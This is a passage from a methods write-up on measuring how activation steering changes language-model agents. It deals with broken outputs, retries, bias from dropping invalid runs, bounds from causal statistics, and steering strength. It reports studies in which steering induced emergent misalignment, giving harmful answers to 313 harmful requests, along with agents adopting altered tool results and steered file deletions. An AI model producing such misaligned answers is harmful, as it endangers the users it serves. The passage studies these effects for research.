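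The results from Qwen3-30B are better evidence that the direction affects trust. At strength 0.25, adoption fell from 58% to 45% with no failures. Accuracy with altered results rose from 23% to 29%, and accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%.

At strength 1, the same model's adoption rate of only 3% is weak evidence of near-immunity to bad tools, because 38% of runs failed and the model got only 10% of problems right when the tool returned correct results. With altered results, 57 of the 100 runs ended in a number that was neither correct nor an altered value from the tool. These runs parsed, so they were not counted as failures. The drop in accuracy with correct results revealed the damage, which the researchers also note.

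### How failures grow over many turns

These experiments allowed only a handful of turns. Longer tasks give an intervention more chances to break the output. If each turn is valid with probability q, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the run, the share of intact runs after T turns is

q^T

If each turn has a 99% chance of producing valid output, about 90% of ten-turn runs are intact. If a steering vector lowers that chance to 95%, about 60% are. Suppose the agent takes the measured action in half of the intact runs, with or without steering. If broken runs are scored as 0, the measured rate falls from 45% to 30%.

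*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that the success rate drops to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(q) turns, where q is the accuracy per turn. Half of the runs would be broken after about 14 turns at 95% accuracy and about 69 turns at 99%. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The paper's experiments show that accuracy is often not constant.

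Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to look up a word on each turn and keep a running total. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and more errors lowered it further. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models still showed this tendency, but models that reasoned before answering largely did not.

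The errors in that experiment were wrong sums, not unreadable output. If malformed calls have the same effect, a steering vector turned off after the third turn could still lead to more failures later, because those calls would remain in the history.

Correcting errors can keep them from compounding over a long run. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard algorithm for fingerprinting files, in 196 dependent tool calls. The researchers made the elementary steps reliable by sampling them repeatedly and comparing the answers. If each step were 95% reliable and errors went uncorrected, such a chain would succeed about four times in 100,000.

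Failures can also cluster in particular runs. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models that developers had trained, not steered, to resist attacks. These models failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original models. The agent software treated refusals as recoverable and tried again, but the models failed in the same way each time. Tasks either finished within nine steps or reached the ten-step limit.

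The same per-turn validity rate can correspond to very different numbers of broken runs, depending on whether failures cluster. If 95% of turns are valid and failures are independent, about 60% of ten-turn runs are intact. If instead 5% of runs fail on every turn and the rest never fail, 95% of runs are intact. Researchers therefore need to count broken runs as well as invalid turns.

### Retries as part of the treatment

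Retries can hide most broken output. If steering lowers the chance that an attempt is valid to 70% and the harness allows three retries, 99.2% of turns end in a valid call, assuming attempts are independent. A log of only the final calls would show almost no failures, although the agent needed about 1.4 attempts per turn.

Each failed attempt may also add an error message to the agent's history. Steered runs then contain many more of these messages than unsteered runs, so a difference in the agent's choices could come from the messages as well as the steering. Inserting the same messages into unsteered runs would show how much the messages alone change the agent's choices.

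Retries can distort choices even when the agent sees no error message. Suppose a steered agent tries to write a deletion half the time and a "finish" command the other half. The deletion has several arguments and parses only half the time, while "finish" always parses. If the harness discards failed attempts and samples again until one parses, the agent will delete the file in a third of runs instead of half, because the deletion is harder to write.

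Some harnesses rerun the whole task after an error. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage done by agents, found that its harness repeated a sample up to five times after any error, each time with a new random seed, and kept the last attempt. The auditors call this "hidden resampling" and limited the harness to one attempt. In a steering study, such reruns would replace broken runs with ones that happened to work, without the researchers noticing. The audit also found a fault that gave the agent an empty object instead of the error message when a tool failed. This did not affect the damage scores, because they came from the final state of the system, but anyone interpreting the agent's next action would have misunderstood what it was responding to.

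*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, has an explicit rule to rerun a task if the output was malformed or empty, a tool failed or time ran out, but never because a valid answer was wrong. This is reasonable for measuring ability. In a steering experiment, however, it would repeat exactly those runs that the intervention had broken, so the number of reruns would be an essential part of the result.

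Retries also use up time and steps. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agent software, reports that they help with temporary faults but waste the budget when the same error keeps coming back. Errors caused by steering may well persist, since the vector usually stays on during the retry. An agent that uses its allotted steps on rejected calls will carry out fewer actions and may look passive. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) limits steps, calls and retries, and measures success under different caps on tool calls, so that an unstable agent cannot succeed just by retrying indefinitely.

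In studies that count calls, retries can instead make the agent look more active. If a file was deleted but the confirmation was lost, the agent may send the command again, and a simple count will show two deletions. *RetryBench* (2026), which tests how GPT models handle uncertain tool results, recommends reporting separately whether the agent was willing to retry, what happened in the environment, and whether the agent completed its recovery.

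## When broken runs are left out of the analysis

A researcher can avoid scoring broken runs by dropping them and comparing the action rate among valid runs only, but this introduces another error. The intervention affects which runs are valid, so the valid runs with steering may come from different tasks than the valid runs without it.

Suppose an agent gets 100 folders to tidy. Half are easy, and half are hard because they have more files and longer paths to type. Without steering, every run is valid, and the agent deletes a file in 10 of the easy folders and 40 of the hard ones. Steering changes none of these choices, but it breaks 40 of the runs on hard folders, including 32 in which the agent would have deleted a file.

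| | Easy folders | Hard folders | All valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions without steering | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Deletions with steering | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The deletion rate among valid runs falls by 20 points, although the agent makes the same choice with and without steering in every folder where its choice is readable. The rate falls because hard folders make up half of the unsteered runs but only a sixth of the valid steered runs.

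The size of the error depends on how closely validity and the action go together. Let v be an item's probability of giving a valid steered run, and p the probability that the steered agent chooses the action on that item. If breakage on a given item does not depend on the action chosen, then

(rate among valid runs) − (average p) = Cov(v, p) / (average v)

In the example, dividing the covariance of −0.12 by the average validity of 0.6 gives −0.20. If runs on every item are equally likely to break, the covariance is zero and dropping the broken runs does not bias the result. But this is often unlikely, because a deletion usually needs more arguments than doing nothing, and a longer call has more places to break.

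The error can occur even when validity rates are equal. Suppose the unsteered agent gave valid runs on all the easy folders and 10 hard ones, and the steered agent gave valid runs on all the hard folders and 10 easy ones. Both validity rates would be 60%, but the deletion rate would rise from 30% to 70% even though steering changed none of the agent's choices.

### Items that are valid either way

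Statisticians call validity a post-treatment variable, because the treatment can change it. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), citing a 1984 paper by Paul Rosenbaum, explain that simply conditioning on such a variable has no valid causal interpretation unless the variable is as good as random, given the treatment and background characteristics. Randomizing the treatment does not solve this problem, because the selection happens afterwards.

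Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) considers a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life, which nobody can measure in patients who have died. If the drug keeps some very sick patients alive, the survivors who took it may have a lower average quality of life than those who did not, even if the drug made nobody's life worse.

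Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution in 2002 called principal stratification. It groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, uses four groups: patients who would be alive with or without the tube, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. A patient's group does not depend on which treatment the patient received, so comparing treatments within a group gives a causal effect. The average effect among patients who would survive either way is called the survivor average causal effect.

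The same grouping works for an agent's test items:

| | Valid with steering | Invalid with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid without steering** | Always valid | Broken by steering |
| **Invalid without steering** | Repaired by steering | Never valid |

Only the always-valid items have a readable action in both conditions. The folder example has 60 of them, and the agent deletes a file in 18 with or without steering, so the false effect disappears when only these items are compared.

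*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) gives enough detail to do this calculation on real data. Han trained the model instead of steering it, but the selection works the same way. The model first learned to write in a short, plain style and then went through safety training. Han tested it on 8,139 questions about social groups that give too little information for an answer, so the correct response is "unknown". A common measure of bias is the share of stereotyped answers among the questions the model does answer.

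That share rose from 86.2% before safety training to 93.0% after it, as if the training had made the model more prejudiced. Han's counts of how each question moved between categories show otherwise:

| Questions | Number | Stereotyped before | Stereotyped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both times | 564 | 527 (93.4%) | 524 (92.9%) |
| Answered only before | 1,056 | 870 (82.4%) | no answer |
| Answered only after | 11 | no answer | 11 |
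| All answered | 1,620 before, 575 after | 1,397 (86.2%) | 535 (93.0%) |

The share of stereotyped answers barely changed on the questions that the model answered both before and after the intervention. The overall share rose because the model stopped answering about two-thirds of the questions, and stereotyped answers had been less common among those. Han concludes that comparing these shares cannot show a change in the model's preferences, however carefully the researcher reports the comparison.

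Most of the lost answers became "unknown", which is a valid response. But safety training also raised the number of unparseable replies from 0 to 148. Han read them and found that 42 had chosen an option, and 34 of those choices were stereotyped. Han had considered scoring all unparseable replies as counter-stereotyped. That would have made the share after training 74.0% and turned the apparent rise into a large fall.

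Replies were unparseable partly because the parser could not recognize an option letter attached directly to a Korean character. Researchers should therefore read the raw text of unparseable replies before applying statistical corrections. Whoever reads and labels them should not know which condition each reply came from, because expectations about steering could influence the labels.

Researchers can set some post-treatment variables themselves. In another of Han's tests, the model trained to write briefly gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the risk warnings expected in investment advice. Han first adjusted for reply length in a regression, which reversed the sign of the difference, but rejected that analysis because the training had changed the length. Han then instructed both models to write replies of a given length. The gap was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters and indistinguishable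 from zero at 100 and 200. Similarly, if steered agents often run into a token limit, testing both conditions at several limits is better than comparing only the runs that happened to be short.

### Whether the intervention caused the losses

Before blaming steering for the missing runs, a researcher needs the unsteered failure rate, and in Walsh and Barkett's study of gambling choices it may have been high. They asked Gemma 3 4B for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. Three other language models had written 216 prompts each. At a steering strength of −50, the share of replies that did not contain exactly two whole numbers depended heavily on which model had written the prompt:

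| Author of the prompts | Off-format replies at −50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 106 of 216 | 49% |
| Grok-fast | 70 of 216 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 216 | 21% |

Dropping the off-format replies cuts Sonnet's prompts from a third of the sample to about a quarter. If those prompts tend to elicit larger or smaller wagers than the others, this change in the mix will by itself shift the average wager.

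Walsh and Barkett compare each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt, and drop the pair if either is unusable. At a steering strength of −50, this left 478 of 648 pairs. The median change was zero for both the wager and the risk rating at every strength. The average wager rose by 11.80 francs at −50 and by 7.24 francs at +50, but a direction that controlled risk-taking should have raised it at one strength and lowered it at the other. Under a stricter filter that kept only replies with exactly two whole numbers, the average rise at −50 was 7.22 francs. So format errors probably did not hide a large effect on the remaining prompts.

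It is less clear that steering caused the format errors. The number of usable pairs stayed between 473 and 483 at all five steering strengths, and tripling the strength from 50 to 150 reduced it by only three. Gemma may have already failed on most of the missing prompts without steering, or even the weakest steering may have caused errors on every prompt prone to them. Distinguishing these explanations requires the unsteered error rate, but the counts by author are for −50 only. Walsh and Barkett's Appendix C, which plots off-format replies by strength and author, may show the unsteered rate.

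Their tests show that the format is hard to follow even without steering. Across 25 unsteered models, 98.3% of replies had a usable wager, but only 90.6% had a usable risk rating.

### Different results from the same replies

Dropping incomplete pairs and scoring failures as "no" can give opposite answers. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. Each model answered the same question about itself with an alteration in place and without one. Ferrara measured detection by

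d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the rate at which the model reports a change when there is one, F is the rate when there is none, and z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that reports changes equally often in both cases scores zero.

| Treatment of unparseable replies | Test on many kinds of alteration | Test at several strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole pair | 0.022 | 0.0039 |
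| Score as "no change reported" | −0.061 | −0.122 |

In the test at several strengths, dropping incomplete pairs gave a 95% interval of 0.0017 to 0.0062, while scoring failures as "no change" gave an interval of −0.134 to −0.109. The two intervals lie on opposite sides of zero. Ferrara treats neither result as evidence of detection, because the first effect is tiny and the second comes from the failures.

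In the test on many kinds of alteration, 14.4% of replies were unparseable with the alteration and 11.1% without it, so altered trials were automatically scored "no" more often. How much this mattered depended on a model's usual answer. Mistral 7B reported a change on about nine in ten readable trials in a related test, whether or not there was one. Its failure rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with the alteration, and scoring the failures as "no" lowered its d′ by 0.250. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 2.7 points and d′ fell by only 0.0004. Ferrara attributes these differences to the gaps in failure rates. Another reason is that Qwen nearly always answered "no change", so scoring its failed replies as "no" gave them the answer they would probably have contained.

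Scoring failures as "no change" can also create an effect. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters failed on more than 80% of trials. The ten complete pairs that remained showed no detection. When failures were scored as "no change", the model's d′ was 0.83, which would look like an ability to notice the alteration.

Ferrara used greedy decoding, which is deterministic, so the complete pairs are the always-valid items. Comparing the two replies within each pair is fair, but it doesn't cover the failed trials, which need a different method.

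### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who will not guess what the broken runs would have contained can calculate the effect for every possibility. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed a general framework for such bounds in experiments with missing data. For a yes-or-no action, the largest possible effect comes from counting all broken steered runs as "yes" and all broken unsteered runs as "no". The smallest comes from doing the reverse:

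largest effect = [v₁p₁ + (1 − v₁)] − v₀p₀

smallest effect = v₁p₁ − [v₀p₀ + (1 − v₀)]

Here v₁ and v₀ are the validity rates with and without steering, and p₁ and p₀ are the action rates among the valid runs.

In the earlier example of file deletion, the unsteered agent deleted a file in 49 of 98 valid runs, so its rate over all 100 runs lies between 49% and 51%. The table compares the steered result from that example with one in which steering breaks fewer runs:

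| 100 steered runs | Possible deletion rate | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 deletions in 60 valid runs, 40 broken | 30% to 70% | −21 to +21 points |
| 19 deletions in 95 valid runs, 5 broken | 19% to 24% | −32 to −25 points |

If 40 runs are broken, we can't tell from the data whether steering raised or lowered the deletion rate. If only 5 are broken, steering must have lowered the rate by at least 25 points on these tasks, whatever the agent would have done in those 5 runs.

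The width of the range is the sum of the two shares of broken runs, which is 40 + 2 = 42 points for the first result and 5 + 2 = 7 points for the second. A researcher can calculate this before looking at any of the choices. If the range is 42 points wide and the expected effect is 10 points, the researcher cannot tell the direction of the effect from the experiment without further assumptions.

The range can be just as wide in practice. For the GPT-OSS agent described earlier, adoption of altered tool results fell from 46% to 31% while failures rose from 23% to 41%. The effect of steering on adoption could therefore be anywhere from −38 to +26 percentage points.

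Ferrara's two rules for unparseable replies don't give worst-case bounds, because neither counts the failures as "yes" in one condition and "no" in the other. With 14.4% and 11.1% of replies missing, the worst-case range for the difference in "yes" rates is 25.5 points wide. The very narrow intervals for complete pairs don't account for this uncertainty.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's yes-or-no verdict on an item shifts when the conversation already contains a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. About 7% of replies were unparseable, and the rate was highest, at 9.7%, for items shown without any history. The main effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Temkit recalculated it with the missing verdicts filled in to make the effect as small as possible, then as large as possible, and got −0.03 and −0.32. The direction stayed the same, but the missing 7% was enough to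 make the effect either negligible or almost twice as large.

These bounds account only for missing outcomes, not for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks, so a claim about tasks in general also needs a confidence interval around each bound.

Worst-case bounds are almost useless when the outcome can take a wide range of values. Walsh and Barkett lost 170 of 648 pairs at −50, and the change in each missing pair could have been as large as 999 francs in either direction. The average effect among usable pairs was about 12 francs, but the average across all prompts could be anywhere from about −253 to +271 francs.

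The method also assumes that the agent made a choice in each broken run and that this choice is only missing from the data. That is reasonable for a deletion call without its last brace, but more doubtful for a string of word fragments, which may not correspond to any choice. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* makes this distinction in medicine, where a dead patient's quality of life is undefined and better measurement would not recover it. When steering prevents the agent from making a choice, a researcher can still ask about steering's effect on always-valid items, but the broken runs contain no choice to recover.

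### Trimming bounds

Economists have a similar problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have a job. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) studied Job Corps, a large US training program for disadvantaged young people. A lottery decided who could enter, but the program changed who had a job, so comparing wages among employed people could still mislead.

Most evaluations of training programs measure total earnings rather than wages, and count people without a job as earning zero. This fairly measures the program's effect on earnings, but it does not show whether the program raised wages or only helped more people into work. Counting every broken run as "no deletion" has the same limitation, because it does not separate changes in the agent's choices from broken calls.

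Four years after the lottery, more than 40% of the people in the study had no job. Worst-case bounds allowed anything from roughly halving wages to more than doubling them. Lee narrowed the range by asking only about people who would have had a job with or without the program, and by making two assumptions:

- **Independence:** who gets the treatment is unrelated to people's potential wages or employment. A lottery ensures this.
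- **Monotonicity:** the treatment affects employment in one direction only. It may help some people into work or keep some out of it, but it cannot do both.

For steering that only breaks runs, monotonicity means that every item with a valid steered run would also have been valid without steering. The valid steered runs then all come from always-valid items. The valid unsteered runs also include some items that steering breaks, and their share is

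(v₀ − v₁) / v₀

The researcher doesn't know which runs these are, but can find the two extremes by removing that share from the top of the unsteered outcomes and, separately, from the bottom.

In the example with 95 valid steered runs, the share is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.98, or 3 of the 98 valid unsteered runs. The unsteered rate on always-valid items was 46 of 95 if all three were deletions and 49 of 95 if none were. The steered rate was 19 of 95, so the effect on these items lies between −32 and −28 percentage points.

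Trimming can give a wider range than the worst-case calculation. If only 60 steered runs are valid, the researcher has to remove 38 of the 98 unsteered runs, and the remaining 60 could include between 11 and 49 deletions. The effect on always-valid items could then range from −32 to +32 points, compared with a worst-case range of −21 to +21 for all 100 tasks. Trimming helped Lee so much because wages vary widely and the program changed employment only modestly. The four-year results, including sampling error, ruled out wage effects below −3.7% and above +11.2%.

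Monotonicity is a strong assumption for steering. In the web-agent study described earlier, one steering vector repaired most hallucinated actions but also broke some valid ones. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the assumption also fails for Job Corps itself, and replaces it with the weaker assumption that the program affects employment in the same direction for everyone with the same background characteristics.

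Lee also describes an approach by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin that doesn't require monotonicity if the two validity rates add up to more than 100%. In that case, the share of items that are always valid is at least v₀ + v₁ − 1. With rates of 98% and 95%, that is 93 of the 100 tasks. Trimming both conditions to 93 runs puts the effect between −34 and −27 points, a range only slightly wider than before. With rates of 50% and 40%, there might be no always-valid items, and the method would give no information about the effect.

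Information about the items can narrow the bounds further. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, use machine learning to do this with many background characteristics at once. In the folder example, difficulty alone is enough. Trimming all folders together gives a range of −53 to +13 points for the 60 always-valid folders. Steering broke no runs on easy folders, so the effect there can be measured without trimming, and it is zero. All the uncertainty comes from the 10 hard folders among the 60. Trimming the easy and hard folders separately narrows the range to −3 to +13 points. Before the experiment, researchers should therefore record features likely to predict breakage, such as the length of the required call, the number of tools and the source of the prompt.

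### Running the same item both ways

Trial statisticians need bounds because they can't observe the same patient under both treatments. Rubin writes that the two potential outcomes "can never be jointly observed". *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* makes the same point about online therapy, where nobody can see whether one person would have completed both treatments.

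A researcher can often run an agent on the same item twice, restoring the files, prompt and history after the first run and changing only the steering strength. With deterministic decoding, any difference between the two runs should come from the intervention. The researcher can then identify each always-valid item and compare the agent's choices on those items. The paired runs also test monotonicity directly, since any item that is valid only with steering violates it.

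Han's safety-training results show how much question-by-question records add. Trimming bounds calculated from the totals alone (1,397 stereotyped answers out of 1,620 before training and 535 out of 575 after) put the effect on always-answered questions between −7 and +32 points. The records give −0.5 points. The bounds are this wide even though monotonicity nearly held, since the model stopped answering 1,056 questions after training and began answering only 11.

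Deterministic decoding is not perfectly repeatable in practice. When Han ran the same model twice with this setting, the number of unparseable replies changed from 148 to 150, so the unsteered runs are still worth repeating. The tools must also return the same results in both runs, which live web searches and anything that depends on the clock may not do. Yap's agent avoided this problem because its tools returned stored responses.

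Steered and unsteered runs are hard to compare turn by turn once their actions differ. Comparing their final outcomes is still fair because both runs started from the same state. To study a decision on turn five, the researcher can save the unsteered agent's state just before that turn and start both versions from there.

When an experiment uses several strengths, each strength has its own set of always-valid items, so the action rate can change from one strength to the next just because the items differ. Using only items that are valid at every strength prevents this, but one very high strength can leave almost none. It is better to compare only the strengths at which most items remain valid and to report the others separately.

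### When the model samples at random

In normal use, most agents sample their tokens at random, so an item has some probability of being valid in each condition. A single pair of runs can't show that it is always valid.

Stricter rules do not solve this. Suppose each run of every item has a 95% chance of being valid, with or without steering, and the researcher keeps only items that are valid in all ten runs with steering and all ten without. Only about 36% of items would pass (0.95²⁰), and which ones passed would depend only on chance.

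Selection can also occur among runs of the same item. If a steered agent's deletion calls break more often than its "finish" calls, deletions will be too rare among the valid runs, as in the earlier example of silent retries. Comparing the same item in both conditions does not remove this distortion, because the runs that break are not a random sample of that item's runs.

Using the same random seed in both conditions is of limited help. Once steering changes one token, the same random numbers apply to different probabilities, so the two runs can then differ for reasons that have little to do with the choice being studied.

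Repeated runs still allow a useful analysis. Temkit ran each item ten times in each condition and calculated a rate for each item. A steering study could do the same and report each item's validity rate alongside its action rate and worst-case bounds. A sensible design would test the causal claim with deterministic decoding first, then use random sampling to check whether the result holds under normal conditions.

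### How far always-valid items represent the rest

Statisticians disagree about whether it is useful to know an effect on a subgroup whose members are unknown. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to studying people who would catch HIV whether or not they received a vaccine: "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which had been the planned main analysis of an HIV vaccine trial. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the subgroup may be small or may not exist, and that identifying the effect on it requires assumptions that no real experiment could disprove.

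With deterministic reruns, the researcher knows exactly which items belong to the subgroup and can count them. But the subgroup may still not be useful, because always-valid items are probably easier than average, with shorter calls and fewer ways to go wrong. A steering vector might change the agent's choices only on difficult tasks, where it also tends to break the output. The comparison would then correctly show no effect on the always-valid items but miss the effect on the difficult ones.

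Unlike in a clinical trial, the researcher knows what the agent chose without steering on every item that steering breaks, and can compare those choices with its unsteered choices on always-valid items. In the folder example, the unsteered agent deleted a file in 32 of the 40 folders that steering broke (80%), but in only 18 of the 60 always-valid ones (30%). In Han's data, 82.4% of the model's answers before safety training were stereotyped on the questions it later stopped answering, compared with 93.4% on the questions it answered both times. Large gaps like these are a reason not to extend the result to the other items. A small gap is only weak evidence that the result extends to them, because items with the same unsteered choices can still respond differently to steering.

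A claim about all the items has to allow for the missing choices. In the folder example, steering has exactly zero effect on the 60 always-valid folders. Across all 100 folders, the steered agent's deletion rate could be between 18% and 58%, compared with 50% without steering, so the effect is between −32 and +8 percentage points. Both results are correct, but only the wider range covers the hard folders where the agent usually deleted something.

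## Steering strength and the collapse of output

The share of runs that break depends heavily on steering strength. A plot of the measured effect against strength is called a dose-response curve. In steering experiments, this curve often rises, peaks and then falls as more runs break, and it is easy to mistake the fall for the behavior going away.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) traced such a curve for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They trained a copy of the model on insecure code, averaged the difference between its activations and the original's, and added the average to layers 0–15 of the original. They then sent the steered model 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was harmful and its coherence score was above 50.

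The number of misaligned answers rose from 1 at strength 1 to 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and 0 at strength 5. All 313 answers passed the coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. Of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3, 40 were harmful. One incoherent answer began with the same markup tag four times in a row. The decline was therefore not a recovery of safe behavior, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading it as one.

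Another zero in their study is much more informative because every answer was coherent. They built a second vector from a copy trained on secure code and added it to layers 22–25 at strength 3, and the model gave no harmful answers to the 313 requests. A table that lists only misalignment rates would not show the difference between the two zeros.

### Why the effect rises and then falls

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a mathematical account of the rise and fall. In the simplified model they analyze, steering at strength α changes the probability p(z) of each possible next token z to

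p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α · M(z))

Here M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after text that shows the target concept than after text that does not. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a researcher steers an agent toward deletion at a point where the next token should be the name of a tool. Without steering, the agent writes `read_file` with probability 90%, `delete_file` with probability 10%, and the bare word "delete", which is not a tool, with probability 0.01%. Let M be 0 for `read_file`, 1 for `delete_file` and 2 for "delete".

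| Strength | `read_file` | `delete_file` | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| 6 | 2% | 70% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

Valid deletions peak between strengths 4 and 5, then decline, even though the vector always pushes toward deletion. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of what the model would write at that strength. This average rises with strength and eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this pattern in eleven real models. At a strength of 200, a few words dominated the predictions. For a vector representing joy, these included "happiness" and "laughter".

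Real models also normalize their activations, which creates a second problem. In the earlier example, where h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering at strength 100 gives (103, 4). Rescaled to unit length, this is about (0.999, 0.039), almost exactly the steering direction, and nearly any other h of similar size would give almost the same result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows, the model's next-token scores stop depending on the prompt, which means an agent can no longer copy a file name from its task.

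For small steering strengths α, the theory predicts that the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², so the added error is small at first and quadruples when the strength doubles. In tests on a million tokens of web text, the error followed this U-shaped curve around zero and leveled off at high strengths. Steering can therefore change behavior with little added error over some range of strengths, but the formula does not give the strength at which tool calls start to fail.

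In the theory, the total probability of the target concept never falls, because the words that become most likely also belong to the concept. But in actual generated text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that punctuation sometimes became the most likely output instead, and the concept then appeared less often.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people, at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the target trait usually peaked at a low or moderate setting and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily toward zero. Mean coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behavior in the prompt instead. Mean relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4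 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so the steered figures probably include strengths well past the peak and are a poor measure of steering at its best setting.

The best steering strength varied by behavior. The effect on personality traits peaked at lower strengths, while a minority of traits, mostly formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could also be used at higher strengths. Therefore, no single strength is safe for every vector, even within one model.

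### What measures of coherence miss

A measure of the steering effect may not register the collapse. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering a model's prose between calm and storm and using a probe to score the effect. The best probe scores came from strong steering in the middle layers, where a judge model found that coherence was falling. In an example from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), strong steering reduced the output to words like "it", "just" and "right" in changing order. The coherence score fell by 90 points, but the trait score fell by only about 10, which on its own would have looked like a slight weakening of the trait.

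Researchers therefore measure coherence separately, most often with a score from a judge model. A judge can detect many kinds of damage, including off-topic answers, but it may fail to detect a missing brace in a tool call surrounded by sensible prose. Coherent text can also be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy in two steered Llama models. Even among answers with the top coherence score, 10–30% were wrong.

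Judge scores can also be missing. Bas and Novak dropped a score if the judge put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers, and treated refusals as missing. If garbled answers are harder to score, the average score leaves out some of the worst output.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

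Word salad usually has high perplexity, but a loop can have very low perplexity because the model soon assigns a high probability to each repetition. Suppose a ten-token phrase appears twenty times. If each token has a probability of 5% the first time and 98% afterwards, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.2, close to the minimum of 1 and far below that of ordinary prose. A steered model may also assign a fairly high probability to its own broken text, so it is better to compute perplexity with the unsteered model.

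A repetition check, such as measuring the share of phrases that occur more than once, catches the loop. It can miss text like the example above, in which a few words recur in changing order. It can also wrongly flag an agent that has good reason to repeat similar calls.

Another approach is to compare the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)), where P is the unsteered distribution and Q the steered one. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. But a successful intervention has to change some probabilities, so a large divergence may reflect either the intended effect or damage.

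Steering can also break a call while the average divergence stays small. Suppose it lowers the probability of a closing brace from 99% to 60%, gives the rest to one wrong token, and changes nothing else in a 30-token call. The divergence at the brace is about 0.46 and the average over the call is only 0.015, but 40% of calls would now lack the brace.

For agents, a format check is the most direct test because it applies the same rules as the harness. *ASA* notes that strict checks reject a call with a small formatting error even when the model clearly meant to use a tool. These checks also accept well-formed calls that are wrong for the task, like the arbitrary ones described earlier. In an airline customer-service test from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, software replaced the agent's chosen tool whenever a readout of its activations indicated a different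 one. A check blocked replacements that did not fit the required format, but the task completion rate still changed by −30 to +5 percentage points.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Steering strength has no common unit, since the same α has less effect when the vector is shorter. *Creative Collision* (2026) blends two vectors, each for a different director's style, and finds that the blends raise perplexity less than either vector alone. Much of this difference arises because the two unit vectors point in different directions, so their average has a length of only about 0.80 and steers more weakly at the same α.

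The same dose can also act differently in chat and in an agent. Researchers usually tune steering vectors in ordinary chat, but an agent has a longer prompt and a stricter output format. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether the tuning carries over. Pinto added a refusal-inducing direction in five models and measured the response at several doses in both settings. Each test used about 200 instructions, worded identically in chat and in an agent framework with dummy tools that returned fixed results.

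Earlier work by Pinto summarized the difference as a ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at one dose. In the new measurements, that ratio varied with the dose from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, so either model could look more or less steerable as an agent than in chat.

Pinto instead fitted a curve to the responses in each setting and compared the midpoints. The curve is a four-parameter logistic, which has a starting level r₀, a final level r₁, a slope s and a midpoint m. A common form is

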